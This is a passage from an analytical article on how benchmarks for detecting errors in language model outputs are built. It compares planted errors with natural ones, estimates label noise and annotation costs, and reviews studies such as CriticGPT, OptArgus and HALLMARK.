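| ReaLMistake, Llama 2 70B's answers | 6 minutes | 81% | 7 minutes |
| ReaLMistake, GPT-4's answers | 6 minutes | 62% | 10 minutes |
| DeepFact, leaving out planted errors | 25 minutes | 27% | 1.6 hours |
| Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4's solutions | 2.6 hours | 94% | 2.7 hours |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions | 2.6 hours | 70% | 3.6 hours |

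ProcessBench does not report how many hours its experts spent, so its labeling effort has to be counted in readings. At least three experts read each solution. The researchers kept about 70% of the solutions, and 65% of those were faulty, which works out to at least 6.6 expert readings per faulty solution.

In both collections that allow a comparison, mistakes by the stronger models cost more to find. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so annotators read more correct outputs for each faulty one. The mistakes that remain also tend to be harder to spot, so reading takes longer. The table understates this second effect because it uses one average reading time per collection.

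The formula also underestimates labeling costs at low base rates because it assumes that faulty and sound outputs take the same time to read. An annotator who labels only the first wrong step can stop reading there, but has to read a sound solution to the end.

The annotation time per error also depends on what counts as one error. Hard2Verify's annotators marked 780 steps as wrong in 500 hours, or one about every 39 minutes. But many of those steps count as wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake. The number of faulty solutions, 158, is therefore a better guide to how many separate mistakes the annotators found, though some solutions contain more than one.

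### Cheaper errors from a different sample

Researchers can reduce the labeling time per error by choosing tasks that models often get wrong. Kamoi and colleagues designed their tasks this way, which is why each faulty answer took them 8 minutes to find instead of 2 hours. Huang and colleagues chose important or risky claims, so the share of unsupported claims in their sample, 27%, is probably higher than in a whole report. As with elicited errors generally, the drawback is that the sample contains too many of the mistakes that the chosen tasks provoke.

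Experts can also save time by reading only the outputs that a program flags as suspicious. In the first section's invented example with a 5% base rate, the detector flagged 125 of 1,000 outputs and caught 30 of the 50 faulty ones. If experts read only the flagged outputs, at six minutes each, they spend an average of 25 minutes per confirmed error instead of 2 hours.

However, the experts never see the other 20 faulty outputs, which are the ones the detector missed. A dataset built this way makes similar detectors look better than they are. DeltaBench may have this weakness, because its texts came largely from responses that automatic checks had rejected. The remedy is to have experts also read a random sample of the outputs that passed, and to give the mistakes found there more weight. This adds back some of the cost of expert labelling, because most of those outputs are sound.

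### Specialists tested on hidden claims

Researchers usually defend their labels by showing that annotators agree, but annotators can agree and still be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' pilot study of research reports, an annotator who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models worked more slowly and made more errors on a report about another language model topic, document retrieval. Second annotators from a neighbouring speciality often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

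The researchers therefore tested their annotators on claims with known answers. The annotators were doctoral students who had published as first authors in their fields, which included control theory, public health and education. Each wrote six research questions, and three AI research systems answered them with long reports. The annotators then picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking.

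Among the 621 claims in the test set, the researchers hid 143 whose status they already knew. Of these, 23 were true claims with a clear source. They had altered the other 120 to introduce a mistake, for instance by reversing cause and effect or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. The annotators knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

The specialists classified only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). An annotator who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The published figures don't separate results for true and altered claims, but only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the 56 wrong answers must have been on altered claims. The specialists therefore missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted mistakes, or 28% to 47%.

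About a month after the labelling, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so a faulty answer key doesn't explain the result.

The result applies to an unusually hard kind of checking. The specialists had to compare each claim with the whole scientific literature, and a single difficult claim could take hours. In ReaLMistake's fact-checking task, where the prompt supplies all the evidence, experts caught about 95% of GPT-4's faulty answers. Most of the hidden claims also contained planted mistakes, and the specialists may have been better or worse at spotting mistakes that the report-writing systems made themselves. Still, expertise, motivation and confidence were not enough to make these labels reliable.

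### What revision changed

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists revise their labels in three rounds. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and gave evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist compared the agent's case with the case for the current label and decided whether to change it. The agents became stronger from round to round, and the specialists didn't know how good the agents were.

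Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%. The three rounds together took about half as much time as the original labelling, because there were fewer claims and each took less time. In the last two rounds, a claim took about 30% of the time it had taken at first. The researchers calculated that accuracy would still have reached 85.3% if the specialists had reviewed only a random half of the disagreements in each round.

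The figures below break down the decisions to show where the improvement came from. They are the published percentages converted into numbers of claims, and their totals match the first round of revision.

| Before revision | Hidden claims | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
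| Specialist and agent both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. They ended up with 115 correct labels, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the agent. But they fixed none of the 16 labels that both they and the agent had got wrong, because under this method the agent challenges only labels it disagrees with.

The study had no comparison group that revised its labels without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from looking at a claim a second time. The disagreements did at least show the specialists which claims most needed rechecking.

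### Wrong answer keys in physics

Many collections start from an answer key. A program compares a model's final answer with the key, and researchers treat a mismatch as a sign that the model made a mistake. This works only if the question has one right answer and the key contains it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six widely used sets of physics problems and found that the key or the question was often at fault.

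One of the six is CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges written by experts. The physicists reviewed 56 and found defects in 21, but only five errors by the model under test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One challenge is to find the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins, but it doesn't specify which of two common conventions to use for the interaction strength. The resulting energies differ by a factor of four, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable choice. The reviewers repaired 19 of the 21 defective challenges and excluded the other two.

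Each challenge received only one verdict, and a defect took precedence over a model's mistake, so GPT-5.6 Sol may also have made mistakes on some of the 21 defective challenges. Its five recorded errors are therefore better compared with the 35 challenges that had no defect, which gives a failure rate of 14%.

Defective questions also explain only a small part of the model's low published score on CritPt, 32.3%. The model scored 82.6% when Ansari and colleagues tested it on the 56 challenges before repairing any of them. The choice of challenges can't account for the gap either, because even if all the successes behind the published score were among these 56, the model would have scored only about 40% on them. The remaining difference must come from the answer key, the grading or the test conditions. The official answers are not public, so the reviewers worked out their own, with one reviewer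 for each problem. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, which supports the finding that many were unclear.

On four of the other sets, the reviewers looked at all 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. They attributed 143 of the rejections to the question or the key, 95 to the grader, and only 12 to the model. One question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, asks for the value of

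(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄).

The key's answer, −√2, can't be right because a cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. Grader errors were often simpler. In a rope-tension problem, a program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is equal.

Only 12 of these 250 rejected answers were real model errors, so a dataset that included all 250 as natural errors would have been 95% mislabeled. Finding the 12 took 502 expert reviews, including second opinions and the third reviews that settled disagreements. That is about 42 reviews per confirmed error, compared with about seven readings in ProcessBench.

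The count of 12 is uncertain. Two reviewers read 196 of the questions and gave the same verdict on 71%. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, which doesn't affect the count, but in 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. A different panel might therefore have counted noticeably more or fewer model errors, though such errors would still have been a small minority. The reviewers could also see an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have influenced them.

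Labels can be wrong outside physics too. One claim labeled true in SciFact, a set of claims about scientific findings, is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The supporting study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but other research describes rare variants as a known risk. A detector that correctly flags the claim is therefore scored as raising a false alarm. Huang and colleagues tested their own verifier on 188 SciFact claims. Its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after experts reviewed the 29 cases where it disagreed with the labels.

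That estimate is probably too high, since the experts reviewed only the cases where the label and the verifier disagreed. They would have missed any case where both were wrong in the same way. The review of rejected physics answers has the same limitation, because it couldn't reveal wrong answers that were accepted because they matched a wrong answer key.

### How wrong labels distort a detector's score

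If annotators overlook a mistake that the detector finds, the evaluation counts a false alarm. A wrong answer key can instead add a miss, when it marks a correct answer as an error and the detector rightly passes it.

Let R be the detector's true recall and A its true false alarm rate. Let p be the share of outputs labelled faulty that really are faulty, and q the share of outputs labelled sound that are in fact faulty. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, then

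measured recall = pR + (1 − p)A

measured false alarm rate = qR + (1 − q)A.

With perfect labels, p is 1 and q is 0, so both measurements are correct. Otherwise, for any detector that flags faulty outputs more often than sound ones, measured recall is too low and the measured false alarm rate is too high.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. The annotators miss 60 of these and wrongly label 35 of the 700 sound outputs as faulty. They therefore label 275 outputs as faulty, 240 of them correctly, so p is 87%. Of the 725 outputs they label as sound, 60 are faulty, so q is 8%.

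| Invented example, in % | True recall | True false alarm rate | Measured recall | Measured false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100 | 0 | 87 | 8 |
| Detector whose mistakes are unrelated to the labels' | 80 | 5 | 70 | 11 |
| Detector that makes the same mistakes as the annotators | 80 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The last two detectors are equally good, but when scored against the annotators' labels, one appears mediocre and the other flawless. The one that appears flawless scores higher than even the perfect detector because it matches every label, missing the 60 mistakes that the annotators overlooked and flagging the 35 sound outputs that they marked as faulty.

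Wrong labels do the most damage when real mistakes are rare. Suppose annotators catch every mistake but also mark 5% of sound outputs as faulty. If 62% of outputs contain mistakes, about the rate for GPT-4's answers in ReaLMistake, then 97% of the outputs marked faulty really are faulty, but that share falls to about half if only 5% of outputs contain mistakes. As models improve, natural errors therefore become harder to label reliably and more expensive to find, which fits the physics results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

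Large effects can remain evident even when many labels are wrong. GPT-4-0125 caught 12% of GPT-4's faulty answers on ReaLMistake's fact-checking task, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. If its true recall had been 50%, then by the first formula almost four in five of the "faulty" labels would have to be wrong. Experts who relabeled a sample agreed with 94% of the labels, so label error can't explain a gap that large.

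### Labels made with help from models

Language models can propose labels, challenge them or write explanations for experts to check, which can save a lot of money. An expert who spends 25 minutes on a DeepFact claim at $30 an hour costs about $13. The agent from the first round of revision cost about $0.62 a claim, and it classified more of the hidden claims correctly than the specialists had on their own. Huang and colleagues' own verifier cost $1.16 a claim with GPT-4.1. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced that to about $0.21 but made the verifier somewhat less accurate.

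Models can also find errors that people have missed, as CriticGPT did in answers that human raters had called flawless. So labels for long or technical outputs may well be more accurate when made with a model's help.

The remaining label errors may be the ones the model can't detect. In the first round of revision, the specialist and the agent had both misjudged 16 of the 28 hidden claims that still had wrong labels. A detector built on the same model is likely to misjudge many of these claims too and be scored as correct, which moves it towards the last row of the invented example. A detector with different weaknesses would lose points where it judged these claims correctly.

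Huang and colleagues recognise the risk that repeated revision will adapt the labels to the reasoning style or search habits of the agents that challenge them. Their verifier scored 87.2% on the final labels when it ran on GPT-5 and 83.4% when it ran on GPT-4.1, and both versions had helped to revise those labels. The same verifier scored 81.5% when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken no part in the revision. Bias towards particular models therefore seems to add a few points at most. The best detector of a different design, which had also taken no part, scored 69.1%, and some of that gap could reflect bias towards the verifier's search method, which all three versions share.

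Other collections provide less evidence of how reliable their labels are. Pandit and colleagues let Hard2Verify's annotators use language models as aids. GPT-5 was the highest-scoring verifier, and some labels may reflect its judgment if annotators asked it about doubtful steps. A few such labels could explain its lead of under three points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the step task, but not its larger leads over most of the other verifiers. Naik and colleagues used one OpenAI model to describe the errors in their faulty proofs and another to look for them, which carries the same risk.

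Several precautions would reduce the problem. Researchers can use one company's model to help with labelling and test detectors built on other companies' models, though models trained on similar text may still share weaknesses. They can record which labels a model influenced and report scores with and without them. They can also have experts re-check a random sample of cases where the model and the annotators agreed, since reviewing only disagreements misses the mistakes they share. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, and they keep the hidden claims in the collection to measure whether the labels are still improving.

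## The same detectors on planted and on natural errors

Planting an error takes far less expert time than finding a natural one, so planted errors could replace natural ones in most tests if detectors found both kinds equally often. But if detectors find planted errors more easily, they will perform better in those tests than in actual use.

Published comparisons give conflicting results on whether planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones. Systems that review scientific papers did much worse on real mistakes than on planted ones, while programs that check citations did about equally well on both. In OpenAI's study of CriticGPT, the planted bugs were harder for people to find. In all of these studies, the two sets of errors differ in more than their origin, so origin alone may not explain any gap between them.

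### CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that raters had found

McAleese and colleagues built two test sets from questions and answers in the data OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT, keeping only answers in which at least half the lines were Python code.

For the set of inserted bugs, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They could run a critic model on the edited code, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

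The natural bugs came from answers that raters had marked down during ChatGPT's ordinary training, pointing out a clear problem in each. Nobody planted these bugs, but a rater had already found each one, so the set excludes any that raters overlooked.

A figure in the paper's appendix shows the effect of this selection. Contractors reviewed code from both sets, and other contractors judged whether each review was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem. Reviews were more often comprehensive for the natural bugs than for the inserted ones. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. They were harder for people than the natural bugs, although the usual worry is that planted errors are too easy. This doesn't mean ChatGPT's bugs are easy in general, because the natural set contains only those that somebody had noticed.

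To compare the critics with people, the researchers had contractors write their own critiques. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Raters then saw four critiques of the same code at a time, alongside the original description of the bug, without knowing who or what had written each critique.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did (the paper gives the catch rates only as charts). On these bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. They preferred critiques written by a contractor with CriticGPT's help to those written by a contractor alone 60.4% of the time.

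The paper summarises such preferences as Elo scores, the scale used to rate chess players. If one side wins a share p of the comparisons, its lead in Elo points is

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points and a 62.8% win rate to a lead of 91, so the models' advantage over people was less than two fifths as large on the natural bugs. But these win rates compare the models with people, so the lead can also shrink because people do better. The contractors wrote more complete reviews of the natural bugs, which would narrow the lead even if CriticGPT caught the same number of bugs in both sets.

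The direct scores measure different things, so they don't settle the matter either. For inserted bugs, the main score recorded whether a critique mentioned the bug the contractor had added. For natural bugs, it recorded whether the critique was comprehensive. A critique that names one known bug but overlooks another serious problem succeeds only on the first score.

Detectors can also rank differently on the two sets. CriticGPT normally searches through 28 candidate critiques and picks one that scores well and makes enough separate comments. Without this search, it still missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. It was also more cautious about raising problems and had received less training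 than ChatGPT.

A critic's catch rate also depends on how many problems it reports. In one published example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in the neighbouring folder "/safedir2" would have passed. CriticGPT caught this security fault, but it also overstated the severity of other issues in the same program. Across the project, critics that reported more nonexistent problems also caught more real bugs, both inserted and natural. Two catch rates are therefore hard to compare unless the critics raise similar numbers of false alarms.

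### What the inserted bugs were good for

McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs because many of ChatGPT's answers contain no severe problem, and because contractors may struggle to judge an obscure complaint or to notice what a critique has left out. A known bug gives contractors something definite to look for.

When two raters judged the same critiques, they agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer with no description of its fault, but they agreed much more often when the code had an inserted bug that came with a description. The two cases differ in both the origin of the bug and the presence of a description, but the researchers attribute the higher agreement to the description. If they are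 right, a good description would make ratings of natural bugs more consistent too.

Versions of CriticGPT trained only on critiques of unedited code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. GPT-4, rather than people, scored this experiment. The suspected cause is again disagreement between raters, which would have made the training signal noisier.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, to check whether editing had left detectable traces. Small models did poorly, which rules out the most obvious traces. Larger ones did better, as one would expect if they were recognising the bugs themselves. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they weren't relying only on what the classifier had learned.

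### Natural mistakes that nobody had found

Two further experiments in the same study used natural mistakes that no human rater had identified beforehand. In one, CriticGPT (without the search) was run on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of the answers weren't code, the only thing it had been trained to criticise. Whenever it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first had called flawless.

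The critic evidently found mistakes that raters had missed, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT objected to, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Suppose CriticGPT objected to a quarter of the answers, including every answer that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. The share marked down among them would then be 6% / 25%, or 24%, even if the critiques hadn't helped the contractors at all. The paper doesn't give the share of answers that CriticGPT objected to, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from picking out suspicious answers and how much from explaining what was wrong with them. The 24% also doesn't measure recall, because nobody searched the answers that CriticGPT had passed.

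The other experiment used difficult programming-contest problems, for which automatic tests can identify wrong solutions. The researchers sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code, and critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect this is because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce these solutions, while the critic had only one attempt to judge them.

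Within a single study, natural bugs ranged from ones that a rater had already caught to ones that the critic couldn't find, so knowing that an error is natural doesn't help much in predicting how hard it is to detect. Nobody else can repeat these comparisons with newer detectors because OpenAI didn't release the data.

### Scores that cannot be subtracted

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on planted and natural errors in optimisation models. An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision, such as how to route deliveries at the lowest cost. A language model reads the problem in ordinary words, writes down the quantities to choose, the rules they must obey and the objective, and then writes code for a program that finds the best solution. It may mistakenly turn "exactly two" into "at most two", or allow fractions of things that only come whole.

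The researchers started from 484 correct models that experts in the field had checked, and planted one error at a time to make 1,266 faulty versions. They then gave the same 484 problems to 13 language models and had experts label all 6,292 results. They tested two detectors, both running on DeepSeek-V3.2. One examines each case in a single pass. The other, OptArgus, sends each case to specialised checkers for the objective, variables, constraints and code, then combines their findings.

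| In % | Single-pass detector | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct models wrongly flagged | 51.7 | 14.7 |
| Planted errors: first finding in the right broad category | 72.3 | 76.7 |
| Planted errors: first finding of exactly the right type | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| Natural errors: F1 for faulty or sound | 52.1 | 61.7 |

The table's scores on planted and natural errors are not directly comparable, so the 15 to 20 point difference between them does not measure a drop in performance. The planted score is how often a detector's first guess was in the right category, while the natural score is an F1 for judging whether a result is faulty. The experts found 2,084 of the 6,292 natural results (33%) faulty, so flagging every result would give an F1 of 49.8, which the single-pass detector barely beats.

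With one assumption, the natural F1 can be turned into a recall. Rearranging the formula for F1 given earlier, with A for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, gives

recall = F1 × (1 + A × (1 − b)/b) / (2 − F1).

If each detector flags sound results from the language models as often as it flags the 484 checked models, recall on natural errors is about 58% for OptArgus and 72% for the single-pass detector. On planted errors, recall was at least 77% for OptArgus and at least 72% for the single-pass detector, because a detector must have flagged any case where its first guess was in the right category. OptArgus's recall therefore seems to be at least 18 points lower on natural errors than on planted ones. For the single-pass detector, the figures are compatible with no gap.

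The assumption about false alarms could easily be wrong. A detector may flag a language model's correct answer more often than a reference that experts have checked, because the model's answer may look less conventional. If OptArgus wrongly flagged 36% of the sound results instead of 15%, its recall on natural errors would also be 77%. Li and colleagues don't report recall and false alarms separately for the natural set, so the assumption can't be checked against their reported results.

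The planted and natural errors also differ in type. The researchers aimed to plant 30 examples of each of 83 types, and managed at least one for 58 types. Their list has 18 types of faulty objective, but on the natural results, faulty objectives make up under 4% of the labels and faulty variables make up 46%. The natural set also depends heavily on the choice of language models. One small model, Qwen3-4b, produced 397 of the 675 cases in which the code didn't match the mathematics. The researchers left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, because they made too few mistakes on these problems.

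### How the mix of errors can create a gap

A detector can find a larger share of planted errors than of natural ones, or the reverse, simply because the mix of error types differs, even if it is equally good at finding planted and natural errors of the same type. In an invented example, a detector finds 90% of altered figures and 40% of omissions, whether planted or natural. Numbers are easy to change, so 80% of the errors researchers plant are altered figures, while 80% of the tested model's natural errors are omissions.

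| Invented example | Altered figures | Omissions | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for each type | 90% | 40% | |
| Share of planted errors | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Share of natural errors | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Overall recall is the average of each type's recall, weighted by that type's share of the errors. For the planted set it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, and for the natural set it is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference in shares.

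Researchers can correct for this if they have labelled the error types in both sets. They take the recall for each type from the planted errors and weight it by that type's share of the natural errors. Here that gives 50%, which matches the natural result. If natural recall were 35% instead, the remaining 15 points would need another explanation, such as subtler errors within each type. The correction fails for any type of natural error that nobody planted, and it is unreliable for types with few examples.

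### False citations of different origins

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it records where each error came from and uses the same measure throughout. Its detectors decide whether a reference in a scientific paper is genuine. The input is only the reference's details, such as its title, authors and venue, and most of the detectors can't look anything up.

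Valid references came from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The researchers made false ones by changing details of real references, by asking a language model to invent plausible papers, and by constructing entries meant to evade detectors. They also collected false references that audits had found in published papers.

| Share flagged, in % | Number | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
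|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: details of a real reference changed | 410 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| Planted: invented by a model on request | 90 | 65.6 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
| Planted: built to evade detectors | 60 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Collected from published papers | 46 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 93.5 |
| Valid references (false alarms) | 513 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.1 flagged 89% of the 46 natural errors, which come from published papers, and 85% of the planted errors made by altering references. The difference is 4.5 points, but with so few natural cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +14 points. The references written by a model are also planted errors, because the researchers asked the model for false ones, so GPT-5.1's lower rate of 66% on them isn't evidence that natural errors are harder to detect.

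Detection rates vary far more among the planted groups than between the altered references and the natural ones. GPT-5.1 caught every entry built to evade detectors but missed a third of those invented to look plausible. A researcher who tested only one of these groups could have concluded that planted errors are much easier or much harder to detect than natural ones.

The natural references also tend to be wrong in more ways. In the public data, 79% of them have at least two faulty details, compared with 13% of the altered references. More faulty details give a detector more chances to catch the error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 87.7% of false references with one faulty detail and 95.2% of those with several. The researchers' own program for looking up references in databases, bibtex-updater, flagged 74.7% and 100%, respectively.

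The number of faulty details in a reference could affect a detector's overall rate. When these rates are weighted by each group's mix, Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 89% of references with the altered group's mix and 94% with the natural group's. For bibtex-updater, the same calculation gives 78% and 95%. A detector could therefore do equally well or better on the natural references overall, yet be worse at finding a natural error when it is the only one in a reference. The natural references in this group also include only those that auditors found, so any they missed are absent, as with the bugs in OpenAI's study.

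A second collection of natural errors avoids that selection. Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for 84 short literature reviews, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and checked all 636 citations by hand. Kim and colleagues kept the journal article citations that fitted their categories, 172 valid and 169 false. They ran five detectors on this set and on their main one, in which more than 90% of the false references are planted.

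| In % | False references flagged: main set | False references flagged: ChatGPT's citations | False alarms: main set | False alarms: ChatGPT's citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 41.1 | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6 | 86.5 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 | 29.0 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 86.0 |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0 | 92.9 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

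Two detectors flagged a smaller share of the natural errors than of the planted ones, two flagged a larger share, and GPT-5.1 hardly changed. For every detector except GPT-5.1, recall and the false alarm rate moved in the same direction. GPT-5.1's false alarms fell while its recall held. Qwen3-235B's apparent improvement comes mostly from flagging more of everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged little overall, possibly because it has less knowledge of the literature outside machine learning, from which the main set comes.

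GPT-5.1's overall recall is steady, but its recall differs between types of error. Of ChatGPT's false citations, 82% refer to articles that don't exist, and GPT-5.1 flagged 96% of these. It caught only 3 of the 12 citations (25%) that gave the wrong authors for a real article and 5 of the 13 (38%) that gave a wrong title, compared with 45% and 58% of the corresponding types on the main set. These natural cases are too few to prove that subtle natural errors are harder to detect, but equal overall recall doesn't prove that planted and natural errors are equally hard.

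Detection rates depended more on which model made the mistake than on most of these differences. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 94% of the false citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented fewer articles and more often attached the wrong authors to real ones. A dataset of natural errors can therefore also overstate detection rates if the errors come from an older or weaker model than the one people now use.

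### Contradictions inserted into papers and mistakes that authors admitted

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), which tested systems that write peer reviews, found the largest drop from planted to real errors. The researchers planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from artificial intelligence conferences. They used a language model to map each paper's claims and evidence so they could choose statements at different distances from a main claim. They then replaced each chosen statement with one that contradicts the rest of the paper.

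Their own system, which reads a paper in three passes before writing a review, caught more than 70% of the contradictions that involved a main claim, with one success in four attempts counting as a catch. OpenAI's o3 classified whether each review had identified the planted contradiction. In a check of successful detections, it classified 87% correctly, so the real rate may be somewhat higher.

For real mistakes, the researchers used papers posted online and then withdrawn, along with the authors' comments explaining why. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 211 papers.

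| Real mistakes found in withdrawn papers, in % | Exact match with the authors' comment | Similar problem |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system | 16.1 | 26.1 |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0 | 13.7 |
| AgentReview | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| LLM-Review | 2.4 | 5.2 |

All four systems did worse on the real mistakes than on the planted contradictions. The planted set also exaggerated the differences between the systems. On contradictions in main claims, Teo and colleagues' system caught about four times as many as its nearest rival, but on withdrawn papers its lead was less than twofold by either standard.

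One possible reason is that planted contradictions are easier to notice. When people read 50 of them, they rated 34% as not flowing from the surrounding sentences and 8% as obviously written by AI. A system might therefore flag a passage because of its style. The researchers argue that such clues should make their benchmark easier, which makes the older systems' poor results more worrying. That is a fair argument about the low scores, but it doesn't rule out that systems with high scores relied on these clues.

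The two tests also involve different work. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two passages of the same paper. Most of the withdrawn papers are in theoretical mathematics and physics, where the mistake may be a false step in a long proof that nothing else in the paper contradicts. The systems were designed to review machine learning papers. The researchers' own system also cuts off the main text after ten pages, and in a longer paper the mistake may come later.

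The labels are also weaker. One author commented only that there is a flaw in Lemma 9. The review questioned the proof of Lemma 9, but o3 didn't count this as an exact match because neither text is specific enough to show that they mean the same flaw. This is why the researchers added the looser standard, which raised their system's score by ten points.

Finally, people made the mistakes in the withdrawn papers, and language models may make different ones. The experiment is good evidence that success on inserted contradictions doesn't carry over to serious errors in mathematical papers. It can't show how large the drop would be for a model's own errors in the kind of paper where the contradictions were inserted.

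### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Mixed collections can't fill this gap without further information. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) combines five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts described the errors in all five, so the collection is well suited to testing whether a critic has found the actual flaw. But in some datasets the researchers found the flawed solutions by adversarial selection, while in others a model introduced flaws on request and experts then checked or rewrote them. If a critic does better in one subject than in another, the cause could be the subject or the origin of the errors.

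Researchers also test step verifiers on both ProcessBench, whose mistakes are natural, and PRMBench, whose mistakes are planted. The difference between a verifier's two scores doesn't measure the effect of planting mistakes unless the benchmarks have comparable solutions, types of error and scoring rules.

A comparison meant to isolate that effect would have to hold the following fixed:

- The detector, including its prompt, its threshold for flagging and the number of attempts it gets.
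- The measure. Recall should be compared with recall, and a detector should need the same thing to earn credit in both sets, whether that is a verdict, a location or a correct description.
- The false alarm rate on sound outputs of the same kind, because a detector that flags more will catch more of any error.
- The subject, length and difficulty of the tasks, and the model that wrote the outputs.
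- The types of error, their severity and the number in each output.
- The way errors entered the sample. Natural errors that a rater happened to notice are likely to be easier than average, and planted errors that contractors kept because a critic missed them are likely to be harder.

Researchers could meet these conditions by having experts label every output a model produces on a set of tasks. For each natural error, the researchers would plant one of the same type and severity in an error-free output from the same model, then give the detector both sets in random order. Any remaining gap in detection rates would be due to the planting, or to some difference that the experts hadn't thought to match.

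A more practical question for a developer may be how far a detector's published score on planted errors overstates what it will catch in use. Matching the planted and natural samples by error type would hide part of the answer, because an unrealistic mix of types is one way planted errors mislead. To answer this question, researchers should keep the natural sample in the mix the model produces and report recall for each type, so that readers can see where the gap comes from.

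Either comparison needs more natural errors than most of these studies had. Researchers need about 290 errors of each kind to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 70% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Experts would need about 40 hours to label the natural ones at ReaLMistake's rate of 8 minutes per faulty answer, and roughly 800 to 1,000 hours at Hard2Verify's rate for Olympiad proofs.

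## Whether training on planted errors carries over to natural ones

Planted errors are easy to produce, so developers can train a small model on thousands of them to detect errors. Users want the detector to find mistakes that models actually make, so collections of natural mistakes are also used to test detectors trained on planted ones. Most of this research is on hallucination detection.

Some detectors trained on planted errors also found most of the natural errors they were tested on, while others did poorly. Many have been tested only on more planted errors.

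### Why the training data must vary too

Suppose a detector trained on planted errors finds 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones. The natural errors may simply be harder to detect, or the detector may have learned patterns that hold only for planted errors. Comparing the two detection rates isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, researchers need to train a second detector of the same design on natural errors and test both on unaltered model outputs that neither has seen.

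| Invented example: recall at the same false alarm rate | Planted test errors | Natural test errors |
|---|---|---|
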